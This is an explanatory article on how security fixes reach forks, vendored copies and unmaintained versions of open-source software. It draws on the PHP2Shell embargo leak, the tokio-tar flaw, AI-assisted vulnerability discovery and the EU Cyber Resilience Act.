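Kernel developers use a tool called AUTOSEL to search new commits for fixes that belong in the stable branches, and its latest version uses a large language model. It could help find fixes that nobody has labeled as security fixes, like the one for CVE-2019-2215, but people still have to judge its suggestions. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) says that three or four developers review each commit to a stable branch, and argues that this can't last as the number of CVEs grows.

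AI could also take over part of the review. At a 2026 summit, kernel developers discussed using language models to review patches, according to *Reviewing kernel patches with LLMs*. But poor suggestions add to reviewers' work, because they have to read and reject each one. A forum post by fmstrat quotes a complaint from a kernel mailing list that at least half of a recent batch from AUTOSEL were false positives. The writer called this a "very subjective feeling", and it concerns only one batch.

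## PHP2Shell and the risk of publishing a fix before the copies have it

People who maintain forks and copies have to see a fix before they can port it, but once developers publish it, attackers can read it too. In most open-source projects, a fix becomes public when somebody pushes the commit, which may be weeks before a release contains it.

Browser makers call this problem patch gapping. In a July essay for the security training company PentesterLab (2026), its founder, Louis Nyffenegger, argues that AI has spread the problem to every public repository. Working out an attack from a patch used to take hours of skilled reading, so many people didn't bother. Now they can ask a language model to explain the change, and ask again if the first answer is wrong.

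### Embargoes, and who hears early

The usual protection is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who write a fix and agree with the finder on a date to publish. Until then the flaw is under embargo, though maintainers often send fixes for serious flaws to large distributors early.

Small projects do this informally. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) points out that GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so maintainers have to agree on the timetable directly with the reporter.

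Anyone who gets advance notice could leak it, so coordinators favor organizations with many users and a responsive security team. Forks that the upstream maintainers don't know about get no notice, and neither do companies that have forgotten they copied the code. Orphaned forks have nobody to notify. Some active forks are also hard to include because they build and test everything on public servers, where anyone could see a secret patch.

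### What happened with PHP2Shell

PHP, a programming language, powers about 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026). On October 21, 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both involve what PHP leaves behind when a request fails. In one, PHP runs out of memory at the wrong moment and later treats half-finished data as valid. In the other, it keeps using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

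The flaws affected every PHP version from 5.4.0, released in 2012, to 8.5.11, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). They are in PHP itself, so updating a website's own software doesn't remove them. *PHP2Shell and Docker* (Kubisz, 2026) lists container images for budgeting apps, wikis and speed-test dashboards that run PHP with no mention of it.

A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, while working on something else. Nobody could show a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix broke existing programs, made it easier to crash a server or required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team couldn't agree on which drawback to accept, and the work stalled for months. The Foundation, which pays several of PHP's developers, calls the delay a structural failure.

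AI-assisted researchers at the security firm Calif then found the missing attack. They began an audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a working route 12 days later. They used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes the program that paired Calif with PHP. The table combines the Foundation's dates with those in *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

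| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif reports the memory flaw; OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| August 24 | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| September 18 | OpenAI reports more |
| October 16 | One of the finders tells Chainguard, which builds container images, that something is coming in PHP; Chainguard's staff find the flaw that night |
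| October 17 | Chainguard gets the full details and helps test the fixes |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online; PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| October 20, half an hour after PHP's announcement | Calif posts a video of the attack by mistake |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images that contain the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | Time set for the coordinated release |

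Nearly 100 vendors worked under this embargo. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation explained that PHP's developers publish source code, but most users get a compiled version from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or Docker Hub (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies that PHP's team didn't know. Firewall providers such as Cloudflare wrote rules in advance to block the attack.

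Because of the leak, distributors who were still packaging the fix had one day less to finish. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), the developer Daniel Scherzer pushed the commits at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how many operators then spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived.

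### Was Chainguard right to release early?

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said he made the decision because his staff had found the flaw with a basic prompt to an AI model, much was already public, and other vendors in the group had reported attacks. Nils Adermann, who sits on the Foundation's board, replied that those vendors had seen only people probing and failing. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

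Both accounts of the attacks could be accurate. Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before the fix, and OffSeq's decoy servers received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Neither event shows that anyone had a working attack. Whittaker thinks the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

It's hard to tell how much harm the early images did. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which uses data from the company's internet sensors, puts the first related scan at 08:36 on October 21, 55 minutes after Chainguard's release. But the CVE numbers had been circulating for more than 17 hours by then. In principle, releasing the images early moved risk from Chainguard's users to everyone else, much as GitLab's early patch moved it to people running standard Ruby. Chainguard made the images public, so attackers could look for the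 fix by comparing them with the previous ones, but people running Debian servers or forks couldn't install them.

### The comparison with the 2008 DNS flaw

Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, worked on what she calls the first disclosure attempted at this scale. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. He asked her to help gather the people who would have to fix it, and begged other researchers not to speculate in public until users had patched. The patches didn't point to the flaw, and it took some skill to work it out from them. But the company Matasano accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out.

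Moussouris argues that disclosures involving many parties have always leaked. Each additional finder makes a leak more likely, she says, and the research community is now too large for anyone to ask it to keep quiet. AI makes both problems worse. Three groups reported the same root cause in PHP within two weeks. Moussouris also writes that a hint amounts to disclosure when skilled people hear it, and a fourth group, Chainguard, found the bug after hearing only that a PHP bug was coming.

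The timing also differs, which matters for copies. Kaminsky's secret held for almost two weeks after the patches came out, which gave slow users some time, but the PHP secret began to leak before there was a public patch.

### How quickly attacks follow a fix

Nyffenegger gives two examples from July 2026. Researchers mentioned a serious flaw in Fastjson, a Java library, and other people had working attacks before the full write-up appeared. The same thing happened with wp2shell, a WordPress flaw. Discussing the PHP release, Dusch said anyone can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an attack much faster than before.

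PHP2Shell itself was exploited more slowly. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass scanning began shortly after the patches. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts between October 21 and 28, but the first to succeed against one of its deliberately vulnerable machines came on October 28, nearly seven days after the release. Dusch found that several of the attacks shared on social media worked only against a specially weakened container.

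Attackers may have succeeded sooner than the week that one company's sensors recorded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on October 28 that attackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, and that 24 firewalls had been compromised.

In these cases, working attacks seem to have appeared anywhere from before the fix to about a week after it. These are the cases people chose to write about, and none compares attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't. They are reasonable evidence that maintainers can no longer count on a month between a fix and an attack, though the evidence for any particular number of days is weak.

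### Are embargoes losing their value?

The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build working attacks from publicly available clues, so keeping a vulnerability's details private protects users less than it did, according to InfoQ's summary of his article, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He concludes that open-source projects need to patch and release faster. Chainguard's experience on the night of October 16 fits his argument, since the clue was a single remark.

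Whittaker, by contrast, points out that the embargo mostly held that week, the largest hosts had their fixes in time, and the mass break-ins he had expected didn't come. He adds that these flaws were hard to exploit and later ones may be easier.

A few months before his July essay, Nyffenegger argued that AI gives defenders the advantage because it helps them understand reports, write patches and deploy them, while an attacker still has to build an attack and find someone who hasn't updated. He still believes this, though he now thinks attackers have gained a lot too.

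The risk varies from copy to copy. Suppose it takes L days to get a fix into a copy, its maintainers hear about the bug N days before publication, and attackers need E days after publication to exploit it. The copy is then exposed for L − N − E days, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The figures below are invented.

| Copy | L | N | Days exposed if E = 30 | Days exposed if E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
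| Distribution package | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Hard fork, porting by hand | 90 | 0 | 60 | 89 |
| Hard fork, porting with AI | 45 | 0 | 15 | 44 |
| Orphaned fork | Never fixed | 0 | No end | No end |

The optimistic argument fits software that one organization can update for everyone, such as a browser or a hosting service. It also fits large distributions, as long as they keep getting advance notice. Madhavapeddy's argument fits hard forks and vendored copies better. Embargoes never gave their maintainers time to prepare. They helped only by keeping attackers unaware of the bug, and attackers now find out sooner.

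AI can still shorten the time a maintained fork is exposed. In the example, it saves the attackers 29 days and the fork's maintainers 45, so exposure falls from 60 days to 44. The attackers then have almost no time left to save, but the maintainers could still cut the remaining 44 days. This depends on somebody porting the fix, and AI-written ports fail most often in the forks that have changed most.

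### Fixes that need fixing

All of this assumes that the fix works. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory reported as incomplete or bypassable. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported broken had been low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026.

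This may be because more people are checking patches, many with AI, and finding more of the failures, rather than because developers now write worse patches. Yomtov also found that fixes for flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities are reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, and he thinks this is probably because more people study them. The 2026 figure could still rise, because people have had less time to find the faults in recent fixes.

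The cause makes little difference to downstream maintainers, because every copy needs each new correction. In March 2026 the developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, tried to stop it from following links to private network addresses. Their check missed other ways of writing the same address, and closing the gaps took three more CVEs, in May, July and August. A fork that takes three months to ship each fix wouldn't have the full repair until November. Until then its users would be running a version that looked patched, while attackers could learn from the later advisories how to get around the patch.

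PHP had the same problem. On October 23, two days after the release, its developers disclosed a related flaw in the feature that tracks upload progress. They advised users to turn the feature off and wait for the next regular release. Dusch called the flaw minor in comparison and said that anyone who had applied all of Wednesday's workarounds was already safe. Nearly four weeks passed before Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that a fix was about to arrive. Later that day, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had patched seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

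Dusch had explained in October that this was likely because the same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and missing one would mean another release. Yomtov advises developers to attack their own fix before publishing it, and to check that it removes the cause and not just the reported example. This takes time, which makes it harder to shorten embargoes.

### What the remedies would cost small forks

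**Shorter embargoes** leave less time for a leak or an independent discovery. If outsiders had a 1% chance each day of finding a flaw, the chance of it staying secret would be 87% over 14 days, but only 49% over 71 days, the time from Calif's report to PHP's release. Much of that time went into writing a fix, and rushing that work would probably have led to more fixes that were incomplete. It is easier to shorten the wait after the fix is ready. Forks outside the embargo would then get the fix sooner and lose nothing directly, but they could still be affected through their suppliers. For example, a small project that builds on Debian's PHP package has to wait if Debian wasn't ready.

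Giving more forks advance notice of a fix would help those that have someone to receive it. But if each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks is about 37%. With 200 recipients, it falls to 13%. Adding a fork with a few hundred users therefore puts millions of other people at slightly more risk. The fork's maintainers would also need a private place to build and test, and someone free to do the work at short notice.

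However, a list made up only of large companies could miss important packagers. *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (Moren, 2026) describes a widely used package source that one person runs in his spare time. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has since published a five-stage disclosure plan, based on the PHP case, that leaves maintainers to decide who learns first. Maintainers probably know their important packagers better than an AI company does, but they can't list forks they have never heard of.

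An upstream project can reach forks it doesn't know about by publicly announcing the date of a critical release, as PHP did on October 20. But attackers also learn from the announcement that there is a serious bug to find. A day's warning seems better than a week's, since it lets a volunteer set aside an evening and gives attackers little time to search. Advance notice to firewall providers also helps, because their rules can protect a copy that never gets the fix, provided its traffic passes through those firewalls.

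Less revealing commits would hurt forks the most. Developers have sometimes hidden security fixes among unrelated changes, but Nyffenegger doubts that this still works, because fatigue doesn't limit how many changes a language model can review. He suggests removing the dangerous feature, making the preparatory changes in earlier releases, or presenting a fix as an optimization or routine cleanup. He isn't sure that projects can do this without giving up the openness they depend on.

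If fixes were disguised, maintainers who pick out individual commits would miss more of them, as Qualcomm missed the fix for the Binder flaw on its Android 8 branch. Spreading a fix over more files also makes it harder to port, and PortGPT did much worse on such patches. A fork's maintainers would have to examine every commit to catch all the disguised fixes, but an attacker needs to understand only one to exploit the flaw it repairs.

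**Releasing the fix and its backports together** looks like the best of the four options for small forks. The maintainers of a fork based on PHP 7.4 can apply a patch written for 7.4 much more easily than one written for 8.5, and they can start on the day the flaw becomes public. Otherwise the wait can be long, as it was for Ruby's double-free repair. The main drawback is that the release has to wait for the slowest backport, which leaves every copy vulnerable in the meantime. Upstream developers also have to patch versions they no longer support, although AI can draft some of that work.

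PHP's team did more to get fixes to older versions than most projects would. Besides patching the four supported series, it helped coordinate backports for older ones, and OffSeq lists source patches for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. The flaws go back to 5.4, but that list has no patches for the seven series from 5.4 to 7.3.

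## Forks and old versions that nobody maintains

A fix protects a copy only if somebody applies it, and some copies have nobody who will. The developers of an end-of-life version have moved on to newer releases, usually on a date they announced in advance. An orphaned fork still has users but no active maintainer, and often nobody announced that maintenance had stopped. Even a busy project can neglect a vendored copy of a library because nobody there remembers that the project contains it.

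### tokio-tar: a patch that nobody released

Tar is a common format for packing many files into one. Programs written in the language Rust can unpack tar archives with a library called async-tar, which other developers forked as tokio-tar. The security company Edera forked tokio-tar as krata-tokio-tar, and Astral, which makes the Python package manager uv, forked Edera's version as astral-tokio-tar. Tokio-tar was the most popular of these forks, with over 5 million downloads, but it appeared to have no active maintainer.

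In August 2025 Edera found the same flaw in all four libraries. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* explains that an archive can give a file's size in two places, an older header and a newer extended one. In a malicious archive, the extended header gives the true size and the older one gives zero. The libraries used the zero, so they didn't skip the file's contents. If that file was itself a tar archive, they also unpacked the files inside it. A scanner that read the sizes correctly would have approved the archive without checking those files. An attacker could use this to replace a Python package's build instructions and run code on the computer of anyone who installed the package.

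Edera had patches ready within a day. Neither async-tar nor tokio-tar published a security contact, so Edera's staff had to track down the right people. They heard back from tokio-tar on August 22 and sent the patch. When the embargo ended 60 days later, on October 21, Astral and Edera published their fixes, but tokio-tar was still unpatched, which left the fork's users exposed even though its maintainer had the fix.

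The number of people at risk is unclear. Automated builds download the same library repeatedly, so 5 million downloads represent far fewer users. One project that Edera contacted, opa-wasm, was safe because it never used the faulty function. Several others didn't reply.

The official record also makes the abandoned fork hard to notice, because it lists only astral-tokio-tar, according to heise online's *Vulnerability discovered in Rust library for tar archives*. That is Astral's fork, one of the forks that got a fix. GitLab's advisory database has a separate entry for the abandoned fork, so scanners that use this database can warn about that fork.

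### Old versions and forgotten copies

OffSeq listed no PHP2Shell patches for PHP 7.3 or the six series before it, so these end-of-life versions still have serious open flaws. PHP is so widely used that if even 1% of its websites ran these series, many servers would need an upgrade or a patch from somewhere else.

OpenCV's bundled libraries had known flaws, making it the closest documented case to a forgotten vendored copy. But OSV's scan doesn't show whether OpenCV's developers had forgotten the copies or had looked at the flaws and judged them harmless.

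Brussels Signal (2025) cites an industry report in which 90% of the projects examined used components more than four years old, and many relied on software that nobody maintained. Age is only a rough guide to whether a component still gets fixes, because distributions backport fixes to some old components and a recent fork may already be abandoned. Lefeuvre and colleagues' count of 1.7 million flagged forks doesn't measure how many orphaned forks have real users.

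### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the whole product they sell, including code they took from someone else. It covers hardware and software used in the EU that connects to another device or a network. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027.

Before selling a product, a manufacturer must check that components made by others don't compromise its security. The Act suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates and whether public databases list flaws in it. The finished product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components.

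After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Security updates are normally free. Suppose a company sells a camera containing tokio-tar in January 2028. If somebody finds a new flaw in the library in 2030, the company has to deal with it even though the fork has no maintainer. The company can write a patch, switch to another library or remove the feature.

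The list of components, or bill of materials, may not reveal the problem, because it doesn't have to go beyond top-level dependencies and can omit a library that somebody copied into one of them. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a related warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery that a bill of materials identifies components but doesn't show whether anyone still maintains them.

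The Act also lets a manufacturer fix only its latest version if users of older ones can move to it free of charge and without paying to change their hardware or software. The manufacturer must state at the time of purchase when support will end. It may keep old versions in a public archive if it clearly warns people about the risks of using them.

Products placed on the EU market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from the duty to fix flaws unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The rule applies to each unit separately, so a manufacturer can be required to fix flaws in a camera it supplied in January 2028 but not in an identical one it supplied in November 2027.

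### Reporting attacks and sharing fixes

Reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026, and apply to older products too. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that also opened on September 11, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026). The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

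According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance on these duties, a manufacturer has to report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The duty to report continues after the support period ends. The owner of an old camera could therefore learn from its maker that attackers are using a flaw the Act doesn't require the maker to fix.

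From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to whoever maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code, but the maintainer doesn't have to accept it. The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 suggests sending the fix as a merge request under a compatible license.

One exception covers components that no longer have a maintainer, and another covers manufacturers that have forked a component and no longer rely on the original project for new versions or fixes. A company that regularly copies upstream's changes into its fork doesn't qualify for the second. The exceptions are sensible, since nobody can report a bug to a maintainer who doesn't exist, but they do nothing for other users of the same unmaintained fork. If ten companies ship tokio-tar, each could write its own fix without sending it to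 the other nine. Each would have to publish a description of the vulnerability after fixing it, which might alert the others, but wouldn't have to publish the patch.

The boundary of the exception is also unclear. Huehn's *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches* would extend it to projects that have been inactive for years. But Edera got a response from tokio-tar, so it's debatable whether that fork had no maintainer. A cautious company would send the report anyway, because doing so takes very little effort.

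All these duties require sending information upstream. The Act doesn't require a project to find its forks and tell their developers about a fix, which was the missing step for Sony's kernel and PANDA.

### Volunteers, stewards and a fork that nobody sells

The Act applies to people and companies that supply software commercially. The publisher of a free library doesn't become a manufacturer because a company uses it, and hosting code in a public repository doesn't count as selling it. According to the draft guidance, asking for donations through a link doesn't make the supply commercial either, unless only donors get security updates, because the donation then works like a price.

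Foundations and companies that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "open-source software stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. Only an organization can be a steward, so a volunteer who publishes a free fork on their own has no duties under the Act.

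The table applies these rules to copies of the same vulnerable library.

| Who is responsible for the copy | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Camera maker, for a unit supplied after December 11, 2027 | Fix the flaw during the support period and report attacks |
| Camera maker, for a unit supplied earlier | Report attacks, but normally no duty to fix the flaw |
| Foundation that supports the library | Steward duties, with no fines |
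| Volunteer who maintains a free fork | None |
| Nobody, because the free fork is orphaned | None |

An orphaned fork falls outside the Act if nobody sells it and no organization supports it. The Act can still protect people who buy a product containing the fork, but not those who download the fork directly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that the Act usually doesn't cover software running on a remote server, which would exclude many old PHP websites.

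A company that adopts the fork and charges for it becomes its manufacturer, while a foundation that adopts it would probably become its steward. Users then have someone to hold responsible, but that responsibility may discourage companies from taking over neglected code.

Some of these details could change. The Commission approved the final guidance on July 27, 2026, but it isn't legally binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says it has yet to be formally adopted. Many people who will have to comply don't know the law. In a 2026 Linux Foundation survey, 66% of respondents were unfamiliar with it, up from 62% a year earlier.

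### Rejoining upstream or replacing the copy

A fork's developers can return to upstream's current code. Edera did something similar when it archived krata-tokio-tar and directed its users to Astral's fork. This is easiest when the two versions are still similar and one has an active maintainer. A hard fork like PANDA has years of its own features, so somebody has to decide which to keep and port them to the new code. AI can draft much of that work, though models often failed at a similar task with old Linux drivers.

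The work needed to replace a vendored copy with a declared dependency depends on the replacement. Edera suggests Rust's standard tar library for people who can't use a patched fork. That library reads the sizes correctly, but it makes a program wait while it unpacks an archive, so developers may have to restructure their code.

A declared dependency still needs updating. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on software security. Of the practitioners, 83% were concerned about the maintenance that comes with frequent component updates, but only 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), then lack of time (22%). AI can save time, but somebody still has to accept the risk that an update will break a working product.

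### Adoption by a distribution

A distribution can adopt an old version and backport fixes to it. It can also remove a program's bundled libraries and make the program use the distribution's maintained copies. Both approaches add to the distributors' workload and help only people who install the distribution's package.

Michał Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, describes that workload at Gentoo, a Linux distribution. He has more than once rushed an update to Gentoo's stable users for a flaw that didn't affect them, for example because Gentoo had already removed the vulnerable bundled library. He did this because scanners would otherwise have reported the package as vulnerable. He has also raised version numbers without any relevant code change so that other tools wouldn't report packages as outdated.

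Real fixes can cause just as much trouble. Górny writes that upstream developers often combine them with new features or changes to a library's interface, and sometimes have to publish a security release in the middle of a major rewrite. Distributors then have to adapt every program that uses the library before they can ship the fix. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, but it doesn't apply this requirement to volunteer projects.

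Górny expects that people who can't rely on other projects will bundle more code themselves and end up with more than they can maintain. This is one packager's opinion, but the current overload could plausibly lead to more forgotten copies in this way. AI could make the problem worse by making it so easy to copy and change a library.

Adoption doesn't guarantee a quick fix either. Debian's *CVE-2025-62518* lists the astral-tokio-tar package as vulnerable in trixie, Debian's 2025 release, and classes the flaw as a minor issue. Newer branches contain the fix. But unlike tokio-tar's users, Debian's users can look up the decision and ask the people responsible to reconsider it.

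### Paid backports

Some companies sell fixes for versions that the original developers no longer support. Socket, for example, advertises patches that remove known vulnerabilities without a version upgrade. *Risky Biz Podcast* (Gooding, 2026), a post on Socket's blog, promotes an interview with the company's chief executive on the subject. Such a service can be worth the money if an upgrade would break an important system or take months to test.

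The sellers earn money as long as their customers stay on old versions, so they have little reason to help them upgrade. They also benefit if customers overestimate the danger of upgrading or of leaving a CVE open that can't affect them. Abby Kearns, who wrote the OpenSSF article, has a similar interest. She runs ActiveState, which helped sponsor the survey, and she repeats the survey's advice to get components from a vetted source.

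A patch that only paying customers receive doesn't help other users of the same copy, but they can apply it too if the seller publishes it. Under the draft guidance, a company that sells a patched edition in the EU is probably its manufacturer, and would therefore be legally responsible for it from December 2027. Buyers should ask how the seller tests its patches, especially if AI writes them.

### Pull requests and warnings

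AI makes it easy to search for vulnerable forks, port a fix to each one and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change for the maintainer to review. This could work well for a maintained fork that has missed a fix. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and repairs flaws, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Google figures that Zorz reports.

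Nobody merges a pull request to an orphaned fork. The pull request still gives users a patch they can apply themselves, but it also points attackers to a copy that will probably stay vulnerable. Sending pull requests to all 1.7 million forks would mostly reach people who no longer use them, and would add to the reports that active maintainers already struggle to read.

An advisory database can mark a fork as unsafe without its maintainer's help by listing it separately, as GitLab's does. A maintainer who has lost interest can also archive the repository and name a replacement. Scanners can then warn people who declare the fork as a dependency, but not people who have a vendored copy.

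Somebody has to judge whether the fork is abandoned. A small library may go two years without a commit because it needs no changes, and a false warning would drive its users away. A program that tested whether maintainers answer email would have wrongly counted tokio-tar as maintained, because its maintainers replied within a day, even though they then released nothing.

| Option | Work that AI makes cheaper | Work that needs an accountable person |
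|---|---|---|
| Rejoin upstream | Comparing the versions and moving the fork's changes | Choosing which features to keep and approving the result |
| Replace the copy with a dependency | Finding the copy and rewriting code that uses it | Accepting the risk of breakage and installing later updates |
| Adoption by a distribution | Sorting advisories and drafting backports | Testing and releasing packages for years |
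| Paid backports | Drafting and testing patches | Standing behind the patches and choosing when to upgrade |
| Pull requests to forks | Finding forks and porting the fix | Reviewing, merging and releasing it |
| Marking a fork as unsafe | Finding inactive forks with open flaws | Deciding that a fork is abandoned and correcting mistakes |

### Who pays for the work?

Companies and foundations announced at least five programs for securing open-source software between May and July 2026. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Athena from Chainguard, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, a financial-industry alliance called OSERA, and NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance. In July the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

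Lightwell alone has $5 billion behind it, but a Red Hat engineer says its mission is to serve Red Hat's business customers whose package versions are at risk. The money could pay for many backports to old versions, since large companies run so many of them. It is less likely to help an orphaned fork unless an important customer depends on it. Chainguard's security chief said that banks had contacted Chainguard because their AI models were finding flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Most users of a small fork can't pay somebody to do that work, as the banks can.

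Open source funding is already very uneven. The Linux Foundation brought in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies heavily on volunteers and sponsors, brought in $2.4 million. A free orphaned fork may have no organization to receive donations or hire a maintainer. A coalition that wanted to help would first have to find someone willing to take over the fork or help its users switch to other software.

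The same applies inside companies that use old code. In the OpenSSF survey, 43% of teams with a dedicated security group or role for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. Money may explain part of the difference, since richer organizations can afford both the role and the repairs. Only 30% of teams had such a group or role, and most of those still left many new alerts for later.
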